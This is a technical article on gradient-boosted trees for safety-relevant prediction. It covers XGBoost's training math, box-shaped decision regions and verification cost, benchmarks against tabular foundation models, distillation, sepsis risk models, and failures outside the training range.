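# Gradient-boosted trees in safety-relevant prediction: strengths, failure modes and verification

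## How boosted trees are trained and what function they compute

Gradient-boosted trees are a machine-learning method that predicts a class or a number from a table of features by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Training builds the trees in sequence, and each one reduces the error left by the earlier trees. The statistician Jerome Friedman developed the method in the late 1990s. Most users now know it through XGBoost, an open-source library from 2014. The method's uses include clinical risk scores, maps of likely ground failure and fault detection in machinery.

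Predictions like these are safety-relevant because people act on them, and a wrong one can get someone hurt. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in a form that an outsider can check. Accuracy on held-out data is part of that evidence, but it is an average and can hide faults that affect only some inputs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) describes an XGBoost model of lateral spreading, the sideways slide of ground toward a river bank or other open edge when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The model was right about 84% of the time, but in regions with few training cases its predicted risk went down as the shaking got stronger. Whether a model has faults like this depends on the exact function it computes, which for boosted trees is simple enough to write out in full.

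### A tree and its leaves

A decision tree sorts a case by a series of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, such as a groundwater depth of 2.5 metres, and sends the case left if the feature lies below that number and right otherwise. The case ends at a leaf, and the leaf holds the output. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, write a tree as

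$$h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in R_j\}$$

where x is the row of features, J is the number of leaves, R_j is the region of inputs that reach leaf j, and b_j is the value at that leaf. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The regions do not overlap, so exactly one term counts for any input.

A single small tree rarely predicts well, so a tree ensemble combines several. The two common kinds are random forests and boosted trees. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, both are the same kind of model once trained, and the same code can compute predictions for either. During training, a random forest grows its trees independently, while boosting grows each new tree to correct the combined prediction of the trees before it.

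### Boosting, round by round

For a yes-or-no question, the label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model's running total for a case, called its score, is the log-odds of a yes, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability of a yes. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a higher score means a higher probability. Because the score is in log-odds, the trees can add any positive or negative number to it and the probability will stay between 0 and 1.

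Before the first tree, every case gets the same starting score. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, a method for proving cryptographically that a model really came from a given training run, take the log-odds of the share of positive cases. In Kumar's data 42% of the sites spread, so a model would start every site at about −0.32. Each round of training then runs as follows:

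1. Compute the current score of every training case, and from it the probability q_i for case i.
2. Compute the gradient g_i, the slope of the loss (the measure of error) as that case's score changes. For the usual logistic loss it is q_i − y_i. XGBoost also computes the second derivative h_i, which is q_i(1 − q_i).
3. Grow a new tree whose leaf values move the scores in the direction that lowers the loss.
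4. Multiply the leaf values by a learning rate η between 0 and 1, and add the result to the scores.

With logistic loss, the gradient is the signed error, meaning the predicted probability minus the true label (1 or 0). A positive case predicted at 50% has a gradient of −0.5, so its score should go up, and a negative case at 50% has a gradient of +0.5. With squared error, the negative gradient is proportional to the residual, which is the true value minus the current prediction, and the new tree fits these residuals. The method is called gradient boosting because it is gradient descent in which each step adds a whole tree.

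The shrinkage in step 4 discards part of each tree's correction. Chen and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the XGBoost library, explain that this limits the influence of any single tree and leaves room for later trees to improve the model. XGBoost sets η to 0.3 by default. Because the trees are trained in sequence, they tend to capture different levels of detail. *LoBoost* (2026) describes early trees as capturing coarse, global structure and later ones as adding finer refinements.

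### XGBoost's objective and the value of a leaf

Step 3 leaves open which tree to grow and what numbers to put in its leaves. Chen and Guestrin settle both with one formula. At round t, XGBoost looks for the tree f_t that makes this quantity small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[g_i f_t(x_i)+\tfrac{1}{2}h_i f_t(x_i)^2\right]+\gamma T+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{T}w_j^2$$

Here n is the number of training cases, x_i is the feature row of case i, and f_t(x_i) is the amount the new tree adds to its score. T is the number of leaves in the new tree, and w_j is the value of leaf j. The bracket is a second-order approximation of the change in the loss. The slope g_i determines which way the score should move, and the curvature h_i determines how soon the slope flattens out. The other two terms penalize complexity. One adds γ for each leaf, and the other penalizes large leaf values more heavily as λ rises.

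All cases in one leaf receive the same value, so the sum splits into one separate problem per leaf. Write G_j for the sum of the gradients in leaf j and H_j for the sum of the second derivatives. The part of the objective that depends on w_j is then G_j w_j + ½(H_j + λ)w_j², a parabola, and its lowest point is

$$w_j^{*}=-\frac{G_j}{H_j+\lambda}$$

Suppose ten training cases fall into one leaf, all with a predicted probability of 0.5, and eight of them are positive. Each positive contributes −0.5 to G and each negative contributes +0.5, so G = −4 + 1 = −3. Each case has a second derivative of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so H = 2.5. With the default λ = 1, the leaf value is 3/3.5 = 0.857. Adding the full value would raise the predicted probability for these cases from 50% to about 70%. After shrinkage by η = 0.3, the tree adds only 0.257, which raises the probability to 56%. The observed share of positives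 is 80%, so later trees can reduce the remaining error.

The penalty λ matters most where data are few. If a leaf has four cases, all positive and each with a current predicted probability of 0.5, then G = −2 and H = 1, so the leaf's value is 2 without the penalty and 1 with λ = 1. For forty such cases, the two values are 2 and 1.82. A related setting, the minimum child weight, prevents any split that would create a leaf with H below a threshold, which is 1 by default. When the current probability is 0.5, a leaf needs four cases to reach that threshold. When it is 0.01, as it may well be for a rare failure, each case adds only 0.0099 to H, so a leaf needs about a hundred cases.

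The same sums decide where to split. Let L and R denote the left and right groups that a candidate split would create, and P the parent node that holds them both. For each of these, write S for G²/(H + λ), which is twice the amount by which the best leaf value lowers the objective before the charge γ. The drop in the objective from splitting, or gain, is

$$\text{Gain}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_L+S_R-S_P)-\gamma$$

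If the ten cases above came from a node of twenty, and the other ten included only two positives, then G_R = +3 and H_R = 2.5. The parent's gradients sum to zero, so without a split the node would make no correction. The split separates two groups whose errors cancelled in the parent, and its gain is ½(9/3.5 + 9/3.5) = 2.57, less γ.

There are too many possible trees to try them all, so XGBoost grows each one greedily. It starts from a single leaf, compares candidate thresholds on the available features, takes the split with the largest gain and repeats. It stops at a maximum depth (six by default) or where no split gains more than γ. By default, it groups the values of each numerical feature into at most 256 bins and considers only the bin edges as thresholds. Users can restrict the search further, for instance with monotone constraints, which prevent the output from falling, or from rising,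 as a chosen feature increases.

Greedy search is known to miss some useful splits because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose that in a balanced table, the answer is yes exactly when two features are both high or both low. Splitting on either feature alone leaves half yes and half no on each side, so the gain is zero, even though splitting on one feature and then the other would separate the classes perfectly. XGBoost's tutorial treats such failures as edge cases and says the approach works well most of the time.

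LightGBM and CatBoost are also widely used. LightGBM grows each tree by repeatedly splitting the leaf that reduces the loss most. According to its *Features* page, this gives lower loss for the same number of leaves but can overfit small datasets. CatBoost applies one test to every node at a given level of a tree. It also computes each case's gradient from models trained without that case's label, to remove a bias that Prokhorenkova and colleagues traced to the reuse of labels between rounds. For numerical features, all three libraries produce a sum of threshold trees.

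### Missing values

XGBoost handles missing values, such as a laboratory test that was never done or a reading lost when a sensor dropped out, without anyone filling them in. Every node has a default direction, which is the branch a case takes when the feature being tested is missing. To choose this direction during training, Chen and Guestrin's algorithm computes the gain of each candidate split twice, once with all the missing cases on the right and once with all of them on the left, and keeps the direction with the higher gain. Only the cases with a value need sorting, and on one sparse insurance data set this made training more than 50 times faster than a version that ignored sparsity.

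The direction learned for missing values can be informative. If doctors order a test mainly for patients who look ill, a missing result is a sign of health, and the model will learn this in training. The model then also depends on why values were missing in the training data. If no training case at a node lacked the feature, the two gains are equal and the data don't favor either direction. The H2O library then sends missing values down the branch that most training observations took, according to its *Missing Values* documentation. If a sensor first fails after deployment, the model therefore treats the missing reading as if it were a common one.

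The format of the input data can also change a prediction. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the software treats zeros as missing values in sparse tables, which leave zeros out to save space, but as ordinary numbers in dense tables. A pipeline that trains on one format and predicts on the other can therefore send identical cases down different branches.

### The sum is constant on boxes

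The trained model computes a sum of step functions, one per tree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe the geometry of this function by starting at the root of a tree, where every feature may take any value. Each test along a path narrows the interval of one feature. The intervals at a leaf together form a box with sides parallel to the axes. The intersection of two boxes is either empty or another box, so the inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree also form a box. They all receive the same score because the same leaf values are added up.

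Such a region is a box. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls the set of leaves that defines it an "output configuration", and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) builds the same regions for a small boosted model of loan eligibility. The boxes cover only numerical inputs. A missing value is not a point on any axis, so a statement about every box does not apply to an input with a missing value unless the description also includes the default directions.

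Kumar gives a two-tree model small enough to list completely. It concerns lateral spreading, and it uses three features of a site:

- g, the depth of the groundwater in metres (no relation to the gradients g_i);
- p, the peak ground acceleration, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity;
- l, the distance in kilometres to the nearest free face, such as a river bank.

Tree 1 tests groundwater (g) first and then shaking (p). Where g is below 2.5, it gives 0.3 if p is below 0.42 and 0.5 otherwise. Where g is 2.5 or more, it gives −0.1 if p is below 0.42 and 0.05 otherwise. Tree 2 gives 0.2 if l is below 1.0 and −0.3 otherwise. The starting score is zero, and the model predicts spreading when the total is above zero.

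| Groundwater g | Shaking p | Distance l | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score | Probability | Spreading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.5 | below 0.42 | below 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 62% | yes |
| below 2.5 | below 0.42 | 1.0 or more | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 50% | no |
| below 2.5 | 0.42 or more | below 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 67% | yes |
| below 2.5 | 0.42 or more | 1.0 or more | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 55% | yes |
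| 2.5 or more | below 0.42 | below 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 52% | yes |
| 2.5 or more | below 0.42 | 1.0 or more | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 | 40% | no |
| 2.5 or more | 0.42 or more | below 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 56% | yes |
| 2.5 or more | 0.42 or more | 1.0 or more | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 44% | no |

These eight rows are the whole model. A site with groundwater at 1.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 and a river bank 0.8 kilometres away falls in the third row and gets a score of 0.70. The score stays the same if the river bank is 0.9 kilometres away, or if the features change in any other way that keeps the site inside the same box. It jumps only when a feature crosses a threshold. The decision boundary, which separates sites with a yes from sites with a no, therefore consists of flat pieces that lie on the faces of boxes. Where groundwater is deep, for instance, the boundary is the single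 plane l = 1.0.

The table also shows how features interact. Stronger shaking adds 0.2 to the score where groundwater is shallow and 0.15 where it is deep, because tree 1 tests both features on the same path. Distance adds or subtracts the same amount regardless of the other features, because it is the only feature in its tree. Ki and Guntuboyina (2026), in *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?*, state the general rule that each leaf is a product of threshold conditions, with at most s conditions in a tree of depth s. A model with trees of depth two can therefore use any number of features, but each term in the sum involves at most two.

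Boosted trees compute a step function, but with enough trees the steps can be small enough to approximate quantities that mostly change smoothly, such as soil or blood chemistry. Ki and Guntuboyina prove that every exact minimiser of a version of XGBoost's objective also minimises the same objective over a much larger class that includes many continuous functions. For functions of bounded complexity in that class, the error of the best-fitting estimate shrinks with the number of cases n at a rate of n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, however many features there are. This helps to explain why boosted trees predict well, but it does not guarantee the result of any actual training run. As Ki and Guntuboyina stress, the greedy search may not reach the minimum. Their theorem also relies on a penalty on the absolute size of leaf values, which XGBoost offers but sets to zero by default, using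 the squared penalty λ instead.

### Why the number of boxes explodes

The example has eight boxes because tree 1 has four leaves, tree 2 has two, and every pairing is possible. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives the general count as 2^(D·K) combinations of paths for K full trees of depth D. When trees share features, many of these combinations match no possible input. If tree 2 tested groundwater instead of distance, with a split at 1.0 metre, only six boxes would remain, because no site could have a groundwater value both below 1.0, as one leaf of tree 2 requires, and at 2.5 or more, as two leaves of tree 1 require.

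Sharing keeps the number of boxes down only when there are few features. In a model with one single-test tree for each feature, two features give four boxes, and each further feature doubles the number because its threshold cuts every existing box in two. With thirty features, the model has only 60 leaves but 2^30 boxes, over a billion. The growth is steeper with more thresholds. If each of d features has k thresholds, they form a grid of (k + 1)^d cells.

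Kumar's full model shows how much the number of features affects the number of regions into which a model can divide the input space. It has 100 trees of depth five with 2,380 leaves in total. Each tree has one fewer test than leaves, so the model has 2,280 tests. Choosing one leaf from each tree, without checking whether their regions overlap, gives close to 10^138 combinations. But the tests use only four features, so their thresholds can divide the input space into at most 571^4 cells, about 10^11. If the same number of tests were spread evenly over forty features, the maximum would rise to more than 10^70.

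Chen and colleagues use this to bound the time needed to check exactly whether any input near a given one gets a different decision. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time is at most proportional to the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. The second expression is polynomial in the size of the model if d is fixed, but both are exponential if d grows with the model. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, although a good algorithm can often rule out large blocks of boxes without listing them.

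## Why boosted trees are the usual choice for tabular data

The columns of a table often have little in common. A hospital record may hold an age, a blood lactate level, a ward code and a yes or no for diabetes, with gaps where nobody took a measurement. Boosted trees continued to outperform neural networks on such data long after networks had become the standard choice for images and language, mostly because of the threshold tests inside the trees. Since 2025, neural networks pretrained on millions of tables have overtaken boosted trees on the standard benchmarks. Trees still need much less computation to run, and they still outperform these networks on some data that matter for safety, including intensive care records.

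### What threshold tests do well

A tree uses only the order of a feature's values. The tests "creatinine below 2" and "log of creatinine below log 2" send every patient the same way, so there is no need to choose a scale before training. An extremely high reading does little harm, because it counts only as the largest value in its column. A neural network multiplies each value by a weight, so a column measured in thousands will dominate one that runs from 0 to 1 unless someone rescales them. Some newer networks also use the order of values. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on one such network, describes an input step that ranks every cell against the training values in its column, so a skewed feature and its logarithm get the same ranks.

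Trees also tolerate irrelevant features, because a feature enters the model only if it gives the best split at some node. In the earlier example of twenty cases, the useful split had a gain of 2.57 (with γ at zero). With 200 cases in the same proportions, the gain would be 34.6. A column of pure noise gains about one half on average at any single threshold, regardless of the number of cases, because its left and right groups differ only by chance. Choosing the threshold with the highest gain from many raises that to a few units, still far below 34.6. The protection is weaker deep in a tree, where nodes hold few cases and even real effects produce small gains.

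In many real datasets, the outcome changes abruptly at some threshold. Doctors start a treatment when a lab value crosses the cutoff in a guideline, and a pump fails when pressure exceeds what a seal can hold. A tree can represent such a jump with one split. A neural network can represent it too, but its training tends to produce smooth functions, and it may need many examples near the jump to fit it accurately.

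In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets, with training sets of up to about 10,000 rows, and the trees performed better. They then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed the training labels, so that neighbouring cases had similar ones, the trees lost accuracy and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the irregular patterns that smoothing removed. Adding uninformative columns hurt simple networks more than trees. When they rotated the tables, replacing the original columns with weighted mixtures of them, the networks outperformed the trees. A tree tests one column at a time, so it benefits when each column means something by itself, as age and blood pressure do. *On the Rotation-Equivariance Geometry of Tabular Foundation Models* cites this alignment with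 meaningful columns as the accepted explanation of the trees' better performance.

Boosted trees also accept missing values through the default directions described above, while a standard network needs the gaps filled first. Making a prediction is little work for an ordinary processor, since a model of 100 trees with depth six needs at most 600 comparisons and 100 additions.

### How large the lead was

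The lead of boosted trees over ordinary neural networks has always varied by dataset. In 2023 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets. On many of them, either the difference between the best trees and the best networks was negligible, or light tuning of the trees mattered more than the choice between the two families. Trees did best on larger datasets and on those with skewed or heavy-tailed features.

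The dispute was hard to settle because earlier comparisons used few datasets. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, cite comparisons with only five or eleven, and show that with fewer than fifty, almost any family of models can come out on top by chance. They gathered 3,030 datasets and ran every model with default settings. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN v2, an early pretrained network, boosted trees had the best score on 31.6%, ordinary networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. These shares understate TabPFN's performance, because the other two families were each scored by the best of several models, while TabPFN had only one. TabPFN also had the best average rank.

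Jiang and colleagues then compared the tables on which each family performed best. These averaged 2,800 rows for TabPFN, 6,100 for the trees and 8,300 for the ordinary networks. The trees' tables also had more skewed features, with a mean skewness of 0.80, against 0.65 for the ordinary networks' tables and 0.63 for TabPFN's. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the trees' reliance on ranks, but that can't fully explain it, because their pipeline had already clipped most numerical features at the 5th and 95th percentiles and spread the values out by rank, for the networks as well as the trees. The pipeline also filled missing numbers with feature averages, which prevented the trees from using their own method of handling missing values. Skewed features may tend to come with irregular relationships, which would fit the 2022 smoothing experiment.

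### Foundation models on standard benchmarks

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, usually synthetic. For a new problem, the user supplies the whole labelled training table and the rows to predict, and the network returns predictions in one pass without changing its weights. The main examples in 2026 are the TabPFN series from Prior Labs, TabICLv2 from the French research institute Inria, and Google's TabFM.

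*TabArena* (2025) introduced the public leaderboard that most comparisons now use. It covers 51 datasets, each split randomly into training and test rows. In the original results, the best ordinary deep-learning methods already equalled or beat boosted trees once both were tuned and ensembled, which means searching over settings and then taking a weighted average of the resulting models. The following figures are from Prior Labs, as of September 2026.

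| Model | Elo, 500–10,000 rows | Elo, 10,000–100,000 rows | Error gap, all tables | Fitting, seconds per 1,000 rows | Prediction, seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1796 | 2293 | 7.0% | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | 1753 | 1986 | 6.1% | 17.11 | 7.00 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1611 | 1788 | 11.0% | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| TabICLv2 | 1553 | 1689 | 11.8% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1349 | 1600 | 16.1% | 1,346 | 0.34 |
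| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1372 | 1572 | 16.4% | 417 | 2.64 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1311 | 1534 | 17.1% | 693 | 1.69 |
| CatBoost, default | 1305 | 1572 | 16.9% | 5.88 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost, default | 1157 | 1366 | 20.1% | 1.94 | 0.12 |

Elo ratings are computed from head-to-head wins, as in chess, and can be compared only within a column. On the smaller tables, TabPFN-3.5 leads the best boosted trees by 424 points, which corresponds to winning about 92% of head-to-head comparisons. On the larger tables, it leads by 693 points, or about 98%.

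Elo measures how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. The error gap measures the margin, as the average share of a model's error that a user would remove by switching to the best method for each table. For yes-or-no questions, the benchmark uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If tuned LightGBM has an AUC of 0.90 on a table, its error is 0.10, and a gap of 16% means the best method would reach about 0.916. TabPFN-3.5's error gap is about nine percentage points smaller than that of the best trees in both size bands, although it wins more consistently on the larger tables.

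Above 100,000 rows, the evidence is less clear. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested eleven models on 142 datasets and found that trees and conventional networks still dominated on the largest tables. But two of the three foundation models in that test did not run on tables this large, so the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 features. Prior Labs also reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the *Beyond IID* datasets, although tuned conventional networks still lead on large tables. The strongest rival to a foundation model on a very large table may therefore be a conventional network rather than a tree ensemble.

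Intensive-care records are an exception. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN-3 on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scores higher on the small sets for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), heart disease and breast cancer. XGBoost scores higher on MIMIC, a database of patients at a Boston hospital (0.819 against 0.792), and on eICU, which pools data from intensive-care units across the United States (0.792 against 0.759). Both of XGBoost's leads are several times the reported spread between runs.

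One possible reason is the pretraining data. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the Prior* that the synthetic tables usually used for pretraining are too regular, with smooth distributions, no missing values and no misleading correlations. They kept the network and its training budget fixed and changed only the synthetic data, adding heavy tails, patterns of missing values and hidden common causes. Accuracy on real tables rose, mostly on irregular ones. Hospital records have all of these irregularities, so an XGBoost model trained directly on them may pick up patterns that were missing from a network's pretraining data. If that is right, any advantage XGBoost has on these records may disappear as the synthetic data improve.

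Trees are vulnerable to wrong labels in the training data, a weakness that is easy to overlook on ordinary splits. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, found their foundation model quite robust to such labels compared with tree-based models. Boosting is prone to this problem because each round concentrates on the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and a mislabelled case keeps counting as an error. However, TabICLv2 fills missing values with the column mean, so it treats a missing test as an average result. TabPFN-3 avoids this by adding a marker for each missing cell.

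### What a foundation model costs to run

Trees no longer have as clear an advantage in training time. With default settings, XGBoost takes about as long to fit as TabPFN-3.5, and the tuned versions take hundreds of seconds because tuning tries many settings. But these timings come from a machine with 24 processor cores and a high-end graphics card, which only the foundation models need.

Memory is a bigger drawback. A foundation model needs the training table, or a stored summary of it, every time it predicts. Prior Labs reports that for a million training rows, this summary takes about 7 gigabytes per copy of TabPFN-3. The model averages eight copies by default, so keeping all eight summaries in memory takes about 56 gigabytes. Qu and colleagues process a million rows with 500 features in 450 seconds, using just under 50 gigabytes of graphics memory. Beyond about 128,000 training rows,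 the running time of TabPFN-3.5 grows with the square of the number of rows. A boosted model with 100 trees of depth six has at most 6,400 leaves and does not need its training data after training.

The licence can also decide the choice of model, because the free weights of TabPFN-3.5 are for research and evaluation only, and Prior Labs requires a commercial agreement for production use. For safety work, the size of the function is probably a bigger obstacle. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and its output depends on every row of the training table, so nobody can list its regions the way the earlier table listed the eight boxes of a two-tree model.

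### Distilling a foundation model into trees

Distillation is a way to get some of a large model's accuracy with only the compute that trees need to run. The large model, the teacher, predicts probabilities for the training cases, and a small model, the student, learns to reproduce them. The probabilities carry more information than the labels because they distinguish a patient with a 55% risk of death from one with a 95% risk, even if both died.

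Foundation models are harder to distil because their input includes the training labels. When the model predicts a training case, it can copy the label, and it gives the true class a probability above 99.9%. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by dividing the training data into five parts. The teacher predicts the labels for each part after receiving only the other four. The student then learns from a mixture of these predictions and the true labels.

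They tried this on 153 classification datasets, with students of 300 trees and depth six:

| Model | Mean AUC | Time per prediction call | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (teacher) | 0.908 | 151 ms | graphics card |
| XGBoost distilled from TabICLv2 | 0.882 | 1.9 ms | one processor core |
| CatBoost, ordinary training | 0.876 | 1.2 ms | one processor core |
| LightGBM, ordinary training | 0.872 | 1.4 ms | one processor core |

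The distilled model is about 80 times faster than its teacher. Tanna and colleagues report that it keeps 96.5% of the best teacher's AUC, but this overstates the benefit of distillation. XGBoost with ordinary training already averages 0.872, which is 96% of TabICLv2's mean. Distillation closes 0.010 of the 0.036 gap between them, a little over a quarter.

The distilled model beats CatBoost on only 51% of the datasets, though its average win (0.021) is larger than its average loss (0.010). Almost all the benefit is on tables with 21 features or fewer, where the mean gain is 0.011, compared with 0.001 on wider tables. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, CatBoost scored 0.978, the teacher 0.972 and the distilled student 0.950. Tanna and colleagues describe the CatBoost baseline as tuned in their abstract, but they used fixed settings for all datasets. On TabArena, tuning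 and ensembling lift CatBoost by only 39 Elo points but XGBoost by 149, so a team that already uses XGBoost should try tuning before it builds a distillation pipeline.

The student is attractive for verification because it is an ordinary tree ensemble whose output is constant on boxes in the input space. An engineer can check it with the same tools as any other boosted model. A proof about the student would not extend to the teacher, but the teacher does not have to be deployed.

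### Predicting death and shock in sepsis

Hospitals might use such models to assess sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs that is caused by the body's response to an infection and can worsen within hours. Doctors commonly judge its severity with SOFA or APACHE II, scores that add fixed points for abnormal measurements. A boosted model can use the same measurements and also learn that some combinations are more dangerous than the separate risks added together.

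*Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* reports two XGBoost models. One uses the first 24 hours of data, grouped into four-hour steps, to predict whether a patient will die. It has an AUC of 0.871 and an accuracy of 87.8%. The other uses the latest 24 hours of data to predict septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, over the next 24 hours. It has an AUC of 0.950 and an accuracy of 95.5%. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common shock was. If one patient in twenty went into shock, a rule that never predicted shock would be right 95% of the time.

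The device that supplies the patient's oxygen is one of the strongest predictors in the mortality model. Staff choose that device according to how ill the patient looks, so the model's predictions partly reflect their judgement. That judgement is useful information, but the model could predict a higher or lower risk for the same patient at a hospital with different equipment or habits.

Testing at other hospitals is therefore more informative than testing on more patients from the same one. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes an XGBoost mortality model by Wang and colleagues with an AUC of 0.873 on MIMIC-IV, the current version of the Boston database, and 0.844 at Chinese teaching hospitals. This drop means that, when a patient who survived is paired with one who died, the model ranks the survivor as the higher risk in 15.6% of pairs instead of 12.7%, an increase of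 nearly a quarter.

Other groups have built models for narrower sets of patients. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* uses XGBoost to predict death in hospital within 28 days for older people whose sepsis has injured their kidneys. Two selection methods cut the inputs to ten that any intensive-care unit records on admission, such as age, lactate and breathing rate. The data came from MIMIC-IV and one outside hospital. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model to Predict Mortality* covers patients whose sepsis disturbs blood clotting. XGBoost outperformed SOFA, APACHE II and two other clinical scores on both internal and outside patients. It also had the highest net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at a chosen level of risk. Net benefit is closer to what a ward needs than AUC because it depends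 on the threshold at which doctors would act.

### Errors that an average can hide

AUC gives every pair of patients equal weight. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients who died, and a model moves one of them from above every survivor in its ranking to below every survivor. That patient may then get no attention, but AUC falls by only 0.01. This equals the average gain from distillation, and a tuning run could easily recover it by ranking other patients better.

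Regression benchmarks have a similar limitation. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) note in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that benchmarks such as TabArena score regression mainly by the error of a single predicted number, which rewards a good estimate of the mean. If half of a group of comparable patients leave intensive care after two days and half after twenty, predicting eleven days for each minimizes squared error, even though none of them leaves near day eleven.

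A random split also suits only some uses. *Beyond IID* gives the example of a table of bank transactions. An investigator looking for past fraud can test a model on randomly chosen rows, but a bank that wants to block new fraud has to test on later transactions. With random rows, the model could exploit patterns that would not be available in time to block the fraud.

Even when a random split is appropriate, the test set contains few cases from regions where data are sparse. Suppose 0.2% of patients have an unusual combination of symptoms. A test set of 10,000 will include about twenty of them, and a model that is wrong about all twenty loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Twenty correct predictions wouldn't prove much either, since a model with a true error rate of 14% in that group would get all of them right about one time in twenty. The combination is just as rare in the training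 data, so the model has few examples to learn from. The reversed predictions in Kumar's earthquake model were in regions like these.

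## Predictions outside the training data

A boosted model returns a score for any row of numbers, even one unlike its training data. A feature may fall outside its training range, as when an earthquake shakes a site harder than any in the data. Each value may be within range but the combination may be new, as when a young patient has a mix of drugs and test results that only elderly patients had in training. Even for familiar inputs, the relation to the outcome may have changed, as when a better treatment lets more patients with the same measurements survive. Checking each feature against its training range can detect out-of-range values but not new combinations. Detecting a changed relation requires comparing predictions with true outcomes.

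### A feature beyond its training range

In the two-tree model of lateral spreading, the only threshold for shaking is 0.42 g. A site with shallow groundwater, more than a kilometre from the nearest river bank, therefore scores 0.20 at both 0.42 g and 5 g. Once a feature is above its highest threshold or below its lowest, moving it further in that direction does not change the result of any test in any tree, so the prediction stays the same. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk failures, gives the general rule that outside a feature's training range, a tree returns the value of the nearest leaf and cannot continue a trend.

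This can hide a faulty input. Suppose a new instrument reports acceleration in centimetres per second squared instead of fractions of gravity, so mild shaking of 0.2 g arrives as 196. In a logistic regression whose score rises by one for each g, the score would jump by about 196 and the probability would be 100% to many decimal places, which someone would probably question. In the two-tree model, the probability for the site above goes from 50% to 55%. Both values look reasonable, but the answer changes from no to yes.

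Predictions usually become constant before the edge of the training data. XGBoost places thresholds between training values, and the minimum child weight prevents it from giving a few extreme cases their own leaf. The outermost leaf therefore averages over a range of high values, and the prediction at the edge tends to be less extreme than the outcomes of the most extreme training cases.

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, trained boosted trees to forecast the monthly spending of each business customer of Field Nation, an online marketplace for technical service jobs. They then used the same model to forecast the total for all customers, which was about eight times the spending of the largest single customer in the training data. The forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low. On public sales data from Walmart, where the total was 113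 times the largest series, the forecast was 496 times too low. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all failed in the same way. A model trained on the oxygen use of single wards would face the same problem if it were used to predict the oxygen use of a whole hospital.

If a model cannot predict more than the largest training value, and the true value is r times as large, the forecast is too low by at least 1 − 1/r of the true value, or 87.5% for r = 8. In 48 fits on synthetic data, Islam and Mohammed found errors of 34% at r = 1.15 and 59% at r = 2, where the formula gives minimums of 13% and 50%. The extra error is consistent with averaging inside the outermost leaves. Larger trees, more rounds and additional features did not help, because none of them adds training cases at the right scale.

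Some measures can also make errors of this kind look worse than they are. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) used XGBoost to set alarm levels for a mobile network. On one day in the test data, a feature measuring inactivity reached 15.3, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in training. The model's R² was −12.46 on one target and −113.44 on another. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean of the test data, so the second score means the squared error was about 114 times what predicting the mean would have given. The paper attributes the errors to the out-of-range feature and recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely. But R² divides the squared error by the variation in the true values, so if these hardly varied, a moderate error on a single day could produce a score like −113.

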